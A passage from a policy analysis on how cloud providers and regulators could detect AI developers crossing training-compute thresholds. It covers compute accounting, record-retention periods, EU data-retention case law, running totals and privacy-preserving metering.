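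A rate-based trigger also flags customers that will never pass the threshold. A company running a chatbot on 20,000 H100s would reach the 180-day rate on its first day, and so would a developer that rented the same machines for a week of tests. The provider could ignore rentals shorter than, for example, two weeks, but a developer could then avoid the trigger by changing providers every 13 days. The trigger is therefore better as a reason to ask the customer about its plans than as evidence that the customer has passed the threshold.

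### Accounting for all the computing at a site

A third method starts with a data centre and accounts for what all of its chips were doing, whereas the other two start with a customer and look for all of its computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this "compute accounting". They mean comparing a site's whole capacity with the work that its users declare, since any capacity left over could have been used for an undeclared training run. Heim and colleagues had earlier used the same term for estimating one customer's use.

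They designed the method for governments that do not trust each other, but a regulator could also apply it to cloud providers. They described three ways to make the comparison:

| What the inspector compares | Total for the site | Amount explained by declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, based on efficiency | Hours for which the chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × the highest likely utilisation) |
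| Operations | An estimate based on power use and other physical measurements | Declared operations, with an allowance for repeated calculations |
| Hours, based on physical patterns | Hours for which the chips were active | Hours in which power use or data traffic matched the declared work |

Utilisation causes the same problem for the efficiency method as it does for a bill. Suppose provider A's customer honestly declares 4 × 10^25 operations, and electricity meters show that its chips were active for 33 million hours. If the inspector assumes that a well-run job achieves 45% utilisation, the declared work accounts for only 25 million of those hours. The other 8 million would be enough for another 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a customer that was honest but inefficient could appear to be hiding a run above the EU threshold.

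An assumption of 34% would clear the honest customer, but a dishonest one that achieved 45% could perform the extra 1.3 × 10^25 operations undetected. Baker and colleagues suggested combining this method with a check of physical patterns, or helping users run their software more efficiently.

With the operations method, the inspector doesn't have to guess how efficient a customer's software is, but does have to work out how many operations a chip performs per unit of energy. That ratio varies with number format, clock speed, temperature and how much data the chip moves. Matching physical patterns avoids that calculation, but a customer might be able to imitate the expected pattern while doing extra work.

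Even a perfect comparison at each site would not be enough to catch the developer in the example unless someone also connected the three declarations. The developer could truthfully declare 4 × 10^25 operations at each provider, and each declaration would match that site's records.

Baker and colleagues would have the declarations include the model's weights, training data and code, which could make this easier. An inspector could then see that the run at provider B started from the weights produced at provider A, and so connect the stages of one model even if the developer had used a different company name at each provider. The inspector could also repeat random parts of the training to check that the declared code and data produced those weights. The check would take place on secure machines that revealed only the result, to protect the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues acknowledged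 that much of the technology still needs to be developed, and that determined users could probably get around it until then.

Small gaps can also add up. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 34% utilisation performs about 1.06 × 10^27 operations a year. If an inspector could not explain 5% of that computing, 5.3 × 10^25 operations would be unaccounted for, and two such sites could hide a run of more than 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues suggested stricter limits for each part of the system, so that several small violations could not combine into a large one. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart warned that inspectors may have to include fairly small data centres.

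Unlike the others, this method works even when customers rent chips under false names, because someone has to explain what every chip was doing, whoever rented it. It also works for chips that a developer owns, which never appear on a cloud provider's bill.

### The cost to customers below the threshold

All three methods collect information about customers that have not passed the threshold, but the amount varies greatly.

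| Method | Does it find the developer in the example? | Extra data about customers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Central body that receives every total | Yes, if it can match the names | Identity, owners and total use of every customer, held in one place |
| Central body with a reporting level of one-third | Yes, if it can match the names | The same details, but only for customers above that level at one provider |
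| Rate-based trigger with a 180-day period | Yes, if it uses one provider at a time | Identity, number of chips and stated purpose of customers with large clusters |
| Accounting for whole sites | Yes, if someone connects the declarations | Declarations of almost all work at the site, possibly including code, data and weights |

A central register of every customer's total would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments, because it would show how much each developer was spending on computing and when its use jumped. Requiring providers to report only customers whose totals pass a set level would keep most customers out of the register. But each provider would still need a total for every customer, to know who had passed the level and to answer the body's questions.

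Accounting for all the computing at a site requires the most disclosure, because the inspector cannot leave out small customers. If 20% of a large site's computing went to customers with a few hundred chips each, omitting them would leave a gap big enough to hide a training run. Secure machines could keep the contents of their declarations private, but these customers would still have to declare their use.

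A regulator could collect less data by combining a rate-based trigger with a central body. Provider A would report the developer to the body when the developer rented 24,000 chips, and the body would ask other providers about that developer only. Customers with small clusters would never appear in the body's records. In the example, the developer passes 10^26 operations on about day 143, while it is using provider C. Its rental from provider A ended on day 57, so A's total would have to be kept for at least another 86 days for anyone to detect the crossing.

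## How long records last and when they become a standing record

By day 143, some of provider A's records from the start of that run will have expired.

### How long providers keep each record

AWS, Microsoft and Google publish default retention periods for many of the records their customers can see. The table lists these along with the defaults for two open-source programs, Slurm and Prometheus. Prometheus often stores the readings that Nvidia's DCGM collects. Providers may keep internal copies for longer, and customers can usually pay to store more.

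| Record | Example | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Any provider | Several years, under tax law |
| Billing detail | AWS Cost Explorer | Current month and the previous 13 |
| Billing export | Files in the customer's own storage | Until the customer deletes them |
| Activity log, such as who started which machine | AWS CloudTrail event history; Azure activity log | 90 days |
| Activity log | Google Cloud's log of administrators' actions | 400 days |
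| Scheduler database | Slurm | No automatic deletion |
| Machine and chip readings | Prometheus | 15 days |
| Machine and chip readings | AWS CloudWatch | 15 days by the minute, 63 days in five-minute averages, 455 days in hourly averages |
| Machine and chip readings | Azure Monitor | 93 days |

How long a provider needs these records depends on the length of the project and on when someone asks about it. If pre-training takes 120 days, later stages take 60, and a regulator questions the developer's compute figure a year after release, the oldest relevant record is 545 days old. EU law also counts training after release, so a developer that keeps training the model extends the period.

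Chip readings expire too soon. The one-minute readings in CloudWatch start to disappear after 15 days, when pre-training is an eighth complete. The hourly averages last longer, and they would be accurate enough for counting operations if the provider multiplied activity by clock speed before averaging. But by day 545, the averages for the first 90 days, three-quarters of pre-training, are gone. Google's activity log no longer contains any records of pre-training by then.

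Engineers use these readings mainly to fix current problems, so they have little reason to keep old ones. Storage costs do not explain the short periods. At eight bytes per reading, two readings from each of 10,000 chips every 30 seconds come to about 460 megabytes a day, or about 250 gigabytes over the full 545 days, which is trivial for a company that runs data centres.

Slurm's records can last indefinitely, but if the customer runs the scheduler, its database may disappear when the customer returns the machines. After 545 days, the bill is therefore the only record that the provider controls and can expect to still have. The bill gives an upper bound on the customer's operations, but the readings that could tighten that bound have expired by then.

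EU rules generally require a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation, including the amount of computation used in training, for ten years after release. For most of that time, a regulator could read the developer's figure but could not check it against chip readings unless someone had deliberately saved them.

### Legal retention periods

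Several laws and proposals set longer periods, but mostly for other kinds of record.

| Rule | What the company keeps | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Foreign customers' identity records | Two years after the account was last used or closed | Never adopted |
| California's SB 1047 | Checks on customers with enough computing to train a covered model | Seven years | Vetoed |
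| US export regulations | Documents on exports, re-exports and transfers | Five years | In force |
| US bank reporting rules | A copy of each cash report | Five years from filing | In force |
| VAT rules in the EU | Invoices | Each country decides; generally eight years in Germany | In force |
| UK VAT rules | Invoices and other VAT records | Six years | In force |
| US federal tax rules | Records supporting a tax return | Usually three years | In force |
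| EU Data Retention Directive | Records of phone and internet use | Six months to two years | Annulled in 2014 |

Every period in the table is longer than 545 days except the Data Retention Directive's six-month minimum. But none of the rules requires a cloud provider to keep chip readings, and only the tax rules cover ordinary bills. Years after a training run, a regulator could learn who had rented the cluster and what they had paid, but not how many operations the chips had performed.

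The rules also differ in which customers they cover. Banks keep copies of cash reports only for transactions above $10,000, and SB 1047 applied only to customers with very large amounts of computing. Tax law covers every customer, as did the Data Retention Directive, the best-documented case of a law that made companies store detailed usage records in case the authorities needed them.

### The EU Data Retention Directive

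*Directive 2006/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Data Retention Directive, required EU countries to make phone and internet companies keep data about their customers' communications to help the police investigate serious crime.

For a phone call, the company had to keep both numbers, the names and addresses of the subscribers, the date, time and duration, and the type of service. For mobile calls, it also had to keep codes identifying the two phones and the location of the mast used at the start of the call. It had to keep data on unanswered calls if it already logged them. For internet access, it had to keep the times when the user logged on and off and the IP address it had assigned. Companies could not keep the content of any communication under the directive.

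Each country chose a retention period between six months and two years. At the end of that period, companies had to destroy the data, except for anything the authorities had accessed and preserved. Only national authorities could obtain the data, and only "in specific cases".

The directive resembles proposals for cloud providers in two ways. Phone and internet providers had to keep only data that they already generated or processed while supplying their services, so they did not have to measure anything new. The directive also covered use by both companies and individuals.

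Courts in Ireland and Austria asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, had brought the Irish case, and the government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 other applicants had brought the Austrian ones. In April 2014, the Court annulled the directive from the date it had entered into force.

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Data Retention Directive even though the retained data did not include the content of communications. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the data taken together could reveal people's daily habits, movements, homes and social relationships. The Court therefore found a "particularly serious" interference with the rights to private life and data protection.

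The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive went further than strictly necessary. It objected mainly to the blanket coverage. According to the key paragraphs, reproduced in the British judgment *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, the directive affected "practically the entire European population", including people without even a remote link to crime. The directive did not limit the data to a particular period, area or group of suspects.

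Just Security summarises the other objections. The directive had no objective criteria for limiting the authorities' access to the data or for choosing a retention period between six months and two years. Its security rules did not reflect the amount and sensitivity of the data, and it did not require companies to store the data in the EU.

The police still had some records after the judgment. The Irish Times' *Data victory for citizens* noted that phone companies still kept data for up to six months for their own business purposes. But they can delete the data once they no longer need it. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* describes the Commission's complaint that providers often delete data, as data protection law requires, before the authorities ask for it.

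### Later rulings on targeted retention

The directive's annulment left national retention laws in place, and the Court had to decide which were acceptable. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), it held that a country could not require general retention of all traffic and location data to fight serious crime, according to an opinion published by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021).

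The Court did allow targeted retention. A country can limit retention by period, person, place or another distinguishing feature, as long as the criteria are objective and non-discriminatory (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*). A short retention period is not enough by itself to make a scheme targeted.

From 2020, the Court also allowed some general retention, depending on the purpose and the sensitivity of the data:

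| Data | Purpose that can justify keeping it for everyone |
|---|---|
| All traffic and location data | A genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable |
| IP addresses of the devices that people use | Serious crime, for a limited time |
| The same IP addresses, strictly separated from other data | Any crime, since 2024 |
| Customers' civil identity | Any crime |

Countries have stretched these categories. Berthélémy and Lund report in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (2026) that the Belgian government's criteria for targeted areas cover almost the whole country. Both work for digital rights groups that oppose general retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that France's public prosecutor has continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994, so one scholar argues that the exception has become the rule.

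The Court may soon change its position again. In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed allowing general retention of traffic and location data for a wider range of purposes. Under his proposal, companies would have to keep different categories of data in genuinely separate stores throughout retention, so that nobody could combine them to draw precise conclusions about a person's private life, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Szpunar still found several of the challenged Belgian rules unlawful, partly because they let companies decide for themselves what to keep and whether to extend the retention period. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

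Berthélémy and Lund object that the proposal would weaken the protections the Court has built since 2014. They stress that the Court treats storing data and giving the authorities access to it as two separate interferences, so storage needs its own justification even if nobody looks at the data. A scheme that would report only threshold crossings therefore could not justify keeping other customers' records with a promise not to look at them.

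The European Commission is considering new EU-wide retention rules. It planned to finish assessing their likely effects in early 2026 but had not published the results by July, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026).

### What carries over to computing records

The Court's rulings concern communications services, which generally do not include renting out accelerators. A court considering a law on computing records would therefore use the rulings as guidance, but they would not decide the case.

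The main difference is that most large cloud customers are companies. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's GDPR protects individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies. The Court of Justice held in *Schecke* (2010) that a company can rely on the Charter's data protection rights only if its official name identifies a person. A record that a developer used 5 million accelerator-hours in March does not reveal anything about a person's home life or friends.

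Companies may still have some protection. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*, the Irish judge who let the case go ahead saw no reason to deny companies the confidentiality of communications. Usage records can also contain trade secrets, such as the date a developer started its next model.

*Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU* criticises the Court for deciding retention cases without considering Article 16 of the Charter, which protects the freedom to run a business. A provider forced to store records and answer requests could rely on that article in its own right, whether its customers were companies or individuals.

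Some computing records identify individuals. Slurm's records include usernames, and activity logs can show which employee started a machine and from which IP address. Under the GDPR, a provider may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. A provider needs the company's account and its hours to count operations, so it could delete employees' names and IP addresses early without affecting the total. Customers who are individuals, such as a freelance programmer with one GPU, would have the GDPR's full protection.

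Providers have a better reason to keep old records for a cumulative threshold than for police requests, because computing on the first day of training counts as much as computing on the last. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that in 2011, about 90% of the data police requested was at most six months old and about 70% was at most three months old, which made it hard to justify keeping data for two years. Lawmakers could set the retention period at the usual length of a training project plus a fixed time for audits, which would give it the kind of objective basis the directive lacked.

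The Court has so far allowed general retention of the most sensitive communications data only where there is a threat to national security. Missing the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission leads to a fine. If a court regarded detailed computing records as similarly sensitive, it would probably not accept the need to meet that deadline as a reason to keep them for every customer.

### The case that invoices exist anyway

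Heim and colleagues noted that providers already store usage data to run their businesses, so supporters of compute monitoring can argue that detecting when a customer passes the threshold requires no new record. A provider that adds up the hours in that data learns nothing the customer had kept from it. Tax law requires the provider to keep its invoices, so it could not delete them early even if the customer asked.

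Providers keep invoices for years, far longer than the 545 days in the example, so a provider that saved nothing else could still calculate an upper bound on the number of operations a customer performed.

The invoices that tax law requires providers to keep may not be detailed enough to show how much computing a customer used. An invoice can satisfy the tax authorities without listing the type of chip or the hours for each machine, and an amount of money does not convert reliably to operations. Detailed metering records do, but AWS shows customers only about 14 months of them by default. If a provider deletes its own copy after the period for billing disputes ends, the remaining invoice may show only that the customer spent $20 million on computing in March.

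A standing record is stored past usage of identified customers, kept whether or not they ever cross a threshold. A detailed billing archive is already one, so using it to detect threshold crossings still relies on a standing record. The argument for using it is that customers have already accepted the archive, so a second use does them little further harm.

### The case that a duty changes the record

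Opponents can reply that a legal duty turns a business record into a surveillance record, even if its contents stay the same. The duty prevents a provider from deleting old data and a customer from choosing a provider that deletes it quickly. It also requires the provider to search its customers' records on the state's behalf.

The Court's ruling on the Data Retention Directive strongly supports this view. The Court treated the duty to keep data as an interference, separate from any later access, even though the Directive covered only data that phone companies already generated.

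American law is less favourable to this argument, at least for basic usage records. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, but it generally doesn't cover information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect the phone numbers a customer dialled, which the phone company recorded for legitimate business purposes. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) expects courts to treat records of a customer's computing purchases, usage and assigned machines the same way, but to protect encrypted data.

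Lu sees a risk in making providers search. If a company searches mainly to help the government, a court can treat it as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to the search. The 2024 Commerce proposal would probably have avoided this problem, because its knowledge standard did not require monitoring. A provider that set up detailed monitoring in response to a new law would find it harder to claim a business reason for the monitoring.

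Chip readings are usage measurements, but the MIT Supercloud experiments showed that similar readings can reveal what kind of network a customer is running. A retention duty would also change these records the most. Keeping one-minute readings for 545 days instead of 15, about 36 times as long, would create an archive that providers have no business reason to keep.

The argument is weaker for invoices. A duty to keep them for 545 days would change nothing, since tax law already requires companies to keep them longer. Those tax rules cover every customer and have not been struck down as the directive was, probably because an invoice reveals much less than a list of phone calls. A duty to search the invoices would still be new. To compare a customer with a threshold, the provider would have to combine bills across months and affiliated companies, which would create a file that tax law does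 not require.

### The case for a screening line

A third position accepts that long retention is intrusive and limits it to customers whose computing exceeds a lower threshold. The provider would keep detailed records on these customers and let the records of the rest, who are the majority, expire as usual. This would answer the Court's main objection to the directive, because the size of a customer's cluster is an objective criterion directly linked to the regulated activity. Heim and colleagues also wanted oversight to cover only companies able to develop or deploy the most advanced models.

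Whether this works depends on how the lawmaker defines the line. Suppose the line is a cumulative total of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and the provider assumes, to be safe, that chips always run at their peak 8-bit speed. A customer would then reach the line after about 140,000 H100-hours, which is 195 chips running for a month or 16 chips, in two ordinary machines, running for a year. Unless the total resets, almost every business customer with a few machines will eventually cross the line, much as Belgium's targeted areas cover almost the whole country. The provider would also still need to keep a running total for every customer below the line.

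A cutoff based on current capacity avoids both problems. If it were set at 500 H100s, or about 220 B200s, which have the same total peak 16-bit performance, the provider could use its current allocations to identify the customers above it. A customer below the cutoff would need more than 688 days to reach 10^25 operations at 34% utilisation, and few developers would wait that long.

Such a cutoff would miss some early use. A customer could train on 499 H100s for six months before renting a larger cluster. By then it would have performed about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU threshold. The provider's chip readings from those months would have expired, but its detailed bills should still exist and would give an upper bound on the computing done in that time.

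The provider could therefore preserve a customer's existing bills when the customer crosses the threshold and start saving its chip readings from that day. European police use a similar method, called a quick freeze, in which they order a company to preserve data it already holds. Mildebrath and González Vidal explain that campaigners and academics have long suggested it as an alternative to general retention. Governments reply that it has limited use because companies may have kept little or nothing to freeze. This is less of a problem for computing, because providers keep bills for so long and a customer usually reserves a large cluster before training starts.

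Existing quick-freeze periods would be too short for the project in the example, which would require about 18 months. An order lasts up to 90 days in Poland, six months in Italy and a year in Portugal.

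## A running total in place of detailed logs

If a provider adds up a customer's operations as they happen, it can delete the chip readings within days and still know, 18 months later, how close the customer came to a threshold. Egan and Heim proposed the core of this design in 2023. Providers would track each customer's total chip-hours and set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

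They did not say what a provider should do at each warning, when it should delete the inputs or when the total should return to zero. A provider that wanted to store as little as possible could fill those gaps as follows.

### Running the count

Every hour, the provider converts each customer's chip readings to operations and adds the result to that customer's running total. If the counters are blank, it uses a default utilisation, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. It deletes the inputs after seven days, which leaves time to correct faulty readings.

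Resetting the total is harder. A single figure has no dates in it, so the provider cannot subtract use that is 18 months old and can only keep the whole figure or set it to zero. A reset every January could split a training run between two totals, so the provider would do better to wait until the customer has had no accelerators for a set time. Ninety days would be too short, and 180 is safer. The developer that divided its run among three providers left provider A on day 57 and passed 10^26 operations on day 143. With a 90-day wait, provider A would erase its total on day 147, only four days after the crossing.

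A developer could still stop below the threshold, wait for the reset and continue from a checkpoint, but this would be slow. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works through a similar case for chips that count their own operations. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10^27 would take ten rounds and at least 30 months.

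A company that runs a chatbot never has an idle period, so its running total only grows. Once the company had explained its use, the provider could reset the total and note the date.

| Level | What the provider does | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Updates the total | The account, the total and the date counting began |
| 50% | Verifies the customer's identity and owners, and adds the totals of its affiliates | Names of owners and affiliates |
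| 80% | Asks what the customer is training and in which number format | The answers, existing bills, and hourly totals from then on |
| 100% | Checks the estimate, reports the crossing if the law requires it, and ends access if the identity checks are incomplete | The total, the date and the assumptions behind the conversion, until the period for audits ends |

Egan and Heim asked for a record of whether the provider had supplied or refused computing above the threshold. The records in the last row cover a little more than that.

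The warnings give little notice if the cluster is large compared with the threshold. At 34% utilisation, 24,000 H100s reach 80% of 10^26 operations on day 115 and the threshold on day 143, so the provider has four weeks to ask its questions. With a threshold of 10^25, the same customer goes from 80% to 100% in under three days. For customers of this size, the provider should start the checks when it assigns the machines.

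Because the total covers all of a customer's work, it may cross the threshold well before any one model does. Egan and Heim noted that a developer's total use could be two to four times the computing in its training run, so a customer whose total has just reached 10^26 may have used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 to train its model.

### How much data disappears

For the 6,144-chip run in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a running total would replace about 1.05 billion logged values. Reading one counter on every chip every 30 seconds for 711 hours produces about 524 million values, and the conversion to operations needs two counters.

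| What the provider keeps | Values stored |
|---|---|
| Both counters for every chip, every 30 seconds | 1.05 billion |
| Both counters for every chip, averaged by the hour | 8.7 million |
| One total per hour for the whole customer | 711 |
| One total per day | 30 |
| One running total | 1 |

The running total lets a provider keep most of the accuracy of the chip readings after the readings expire. It also hides when the customer trained, how often the run failed and what the chips' activity looked like.

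Ordinary backups could recreate the detailed logs that a running total is meant to replace. If the provider's systems save a copy of the total every night, anyone with two successive copies can subtract one from the other to get that day's use, and anyone with a year of copies can work out the use for each day of that year. To prevent this, the provider would have to overwrite the old copies as well as delete the readings.

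### What the provider can no longer do

A provider that keeps only a running total can't always correct it after finding a wrong utilisation figure. Suppose a customer's total is 9.4 × 10^24 operations, and the provider finds it has used the wrong maximum clock speed for H100s, which made its H100 estimates about 8% too low. If the customer used only H100s, the provider can scale up the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. If the customer also used B200s, or the mistake lasted only two months, the provider can't tell how much of the total to correct.

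The smallest fix is for the provider to keep two monthly subtotals for each type of chip, one in accelerator-hours and one in active matrix-unit cycles, instead of a total in operations. The provider can then redo the conversion to operations whenever it learns that it used the wrong peak or number format. Two types of chip over 18 months require 72 numbers. Monthly subtotals also solve the reset problem, because the provider can drop each month as it becomes too old.

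If a provider later discovers that two customers are affiliates, it can easily add their totals, but the sum can be misleading. If one developer bought the other last month, their earlier computing went into separate models. The provider needs to know how much each company used before and after the purchase, and the same monthly subtotals would show this closely enough.

Once the readings are deleted, nobody can run a classifier on them to separate training from other use. Deletion also prevents inspectors from rechecking old usage logs with an improved classifier, which Petrie and Aarne point out could find violations that the first one missed.

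The provider could keep two sets of subtotals, one for training and one for everything else, based on the customer's declaration or a classifier's result at the time. That doubles the 72 numbers to 144, but any mistake in the original label would remain. To check the label again, the provider would need some of the readings themselves. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings a second for 30 seconds, or 270 values. Keeping one 30-second sample a day from one chip would produce about 147,000 values over 545 days. This would be a weak check, since one chip may not represent the whole cluster.

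A running total alone can't settle a dispute. If the customer says it performed 8 × 10^24 operations and the provider's total is 1.1 × 10^25, neither can prove its figure. Before deleting each day's readings, the provider could send the customer a signed copy and keep only a hash, a short code calculated from the readings. Altering the readings would change the code. In a dispute, the customer would return the readings and the provider would check them against the hash. At 32 bytes a day, the hashes for 545 days take up about 17 kilobytes. A customer that lost its copy would have to accept the provider's figure.

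Services that charge by the token have a similar problem, because customers cannot easily check the token count. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes an audit that matches every request the provider accepted to exactly one receipt, then recalculates the bill.

If a provider keeps only a running total, it might understate a valuable customer's total, and an auditor who arrives a year later would have no records to recalculate it from. Under Avellar and Grunewald's audits, cloud providers would instead report each covered customer's total operations twice a year, backed by billing and utilisation records. These records make the total easier to check, but the provider has to keep them for every period it might have to defend. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "relatively invasive".

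With a running total, an auditor could instead choose one random day each month, after the provider has fixed that day's total but before it deletes the readings. The provider would keep the readings from 100 random chips for that day, or about 576,000 values, until the next audit. If it had understated the work of every chip on one day in ten, 18 such checks would have an 85% chance of including at least one false day:

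1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for a design that stores hashes of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the originals, and the auditor asks for a random sample of them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Random checks would miss customers that the provider left out, so the auditor would also need to compare all customers' accelerator-hours with the site's capacity.

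These additions are all far less detailed than a full log, but the monthly subtotals reveal some information that the single total did not. A competitor who saw them could tell when a developer began a large run and roughly when it finished.

### A total that the customer proves

Electricity companies face the same choice between detail and privacy. A smart meter takes readings throughout the day, which can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use, but the company only needs the bill. Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, designed a way for the customer to prove the bill is correct without revealing the readings:

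1. The company sends the customer a signed price list.
2. For each reading, the meter creates a commitment, which hides the number but prevents anyone from changing it later. The meter signs the commitment together with a serial number, and gives the customer the reading and a secret number that opens the commitment.
3. At the end of the month, the customer's own computer or phone calculates the bill. It sends the company the total and the signed commitments, but not the readings.
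4. The company checks the signatures, makes sure that no serial number is missing, and tests whether the commitments add up to the total.

The last step works because of how the commitments combine. A commitment to a reading *x*, with a secret random number *r*, has the form

C = g^x × h^r

where *g* and *h* are public numbers and the arithmetic makes it impractical to work backwards to *x*. Multiplying two commitments adds the exponents:

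C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

Multiplying the commitments together produces a commitment to the sum of the readings. The customer reveals the sum of the readings and the sum of the secret numbers, and the company checks that these match the product. To apply a price to a reading, the company raises that reading's commitment to the power of the price before multiplying.

Complicated tariffs also require a zero-knowledge proof for each reading, which is a proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. A fixed price per unit does not require these proofs, provided the company already knows which price applies. Counting operations is similar to charging a fixed price, because each type of chip has a fixed number of operations per hour. At the 16-bit peak, an hour on an H100 counts as 3.6 × 10^18 operations and an hour on a B200 as 8.1 × 10^18. The method can also prove that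 a hidden number lies within a range, so a customer could show that its total was below 10^25 without disclosing the total.

If a question arises later, the customer can open individual commitments but cannot substitute false readings. Microsoft's *Privacy-Preserving Metering for Smart-Grids* (2016) adds that anyone can verify the final bill in a dispute without trusting the device that calculated it. The patent application *Privacy-Preserving Metering with Low Overhead* (Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2012) lists cloud computing among the resources such a meter could measure.

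But a cloud provider owns the meter and sees every reading before anyone can hide it. The protocol was designed for an electricity meter in the customer's home, and it assumes that the meter cannot send readings to the company after installation. Rial and Danezis acknowledge that the basic version fails if the company tampers with the meter beforehand, for example by choosing the starting point for its random numbers, which would let the company open the commitments. They offer a variant in which the customer creates the commitments instead, but this wouldn't help a cloud customer, because the provider would already have seen the readings.

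The cloud customer also has reason to worry that the provider will overcount its use. *S-FaaS* (2018) addresses this for services that run customers' short programs. A protected part of the provider's processor measures the use and signs the result, so the provider cannot inflate it. A regulator has the opposite concern, that the provider and the customer will agree to undercount, and a signature from a meter the provider controls cannot rule that out.

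The electricity protocol is more useful if the regulator takes the place of the electricity company. The provider would meter the customer's computing and sign the readings, the customer would add them up, and the regulator would see only the total or a proof that it was below the threshold. A customer that did not want to do this calculation itself could use a separate component, like the one Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum (2010) placed between the meter and the electricity supplier in *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing*.

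This arrangement could also catch a developer that uses 40% of the threshold at each of three providers. It would combine the commitments from all three, and the regulator would learn that the sum exceeded 10^26 without seeing any provider's figure. The regulator could tell from the serial numbers if a reading was missing, but not if the developer had left out a whole provider, so each provider would still have to tell the regulator who its large customers were.

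### A log that travels with the model

Petrie and Aarne propose that the chips keep the running total. A security component controls the data that passes between each accelerator and the rest of the cluster. It counts the operations on its accelerator and attaches that count to any data it sends. The receiving component adds the sender to its own log, so the log for a finished model covers every chip whose work could have influenced the model.

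A single running total would count some operations twice, because data moves back and forth between chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. The log therefore needs a separate entry for each chip, holding the highest count received for that chip. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes.

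When the developer exports the model, the hardware can attach a signed certificate containing the log. The count follows the model, so using affiliates or changing providers doesn't affect it, as long as every chip has the hardware. A failed run isn't counted if nothing from it reached the final model. Petrie and Aarne note that the log may miss work on outputs that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic data. The EU counts the computation behind rejected samples, so the logged total could be too low.

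A developer could also try to erase a half-trained model's history by exporting the model and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, the hardware would have to delay incoming data or require an auditor to vouch for it.

The certificate could reveal the size of the cluster and how the work was divided, unless the chips released only the kind of "below the limit" statement that Petrie and colleagues proposed. More detailed logs could stay on site unless an incident required someone to read them.

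This hardware is still years away. In April 2026, Ansari described on-chip metering as being at the research stage and cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years for the chips to become widespread. On that estimate, if a chipmaker began in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, though they estimated that new chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development.

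It would also be hard to get rival governments to trust the same chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could give enough assurance that a highly capable adversary had not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Their design avoids this problem by monitoring network cables. They expect a small team to be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, but it would collect evidence about workloads rather than count operations.

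The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). That mechanism would show where the chips are, but not how many operations they have performed.

### Whether one number is still a standing record

A provider that keeps a running total for every customer still holds a record on each of them, whether or not they ever approach the threshold. A total reveals far less than a log, and this should count heavily in its favour if a court has to decide whether the collection is proportionate. But the provider would still keep a file on a small law firm using one GPU, only because the firm might one day train a very large model.

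Tax law still requires the provider to keep its invoices. The main benefit of a running total is that the provider can measure operations accurately without creating a second, more revealing archive of chip readings.

If the provider sets a minimum size for counting, it doesn't need to keep a running total for most customers. It can set the minimum in the same way as a rate-based trigger, but over a longer period. Over 545 days at 34% utilisation, the minimum is about 630 H100s for 10^25 operations and 6,300 for 10^26. To allow for a customer that splits its work equally among three providers, the provider would lower those figures to 210 and 2,100. It should lower them further if it expects some customers to achieve higher utilisation.

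The minimum used to screen out small customers has to apply to the number of chips a customer holds at one time. If it applied to cumulative use, the provider would need to keep a running total even for customers below it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the audits they propose to customers who use more than a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter. The provider would then have to keep a total for small customers for up to three months, although it could delete the total at the end of each quarter.

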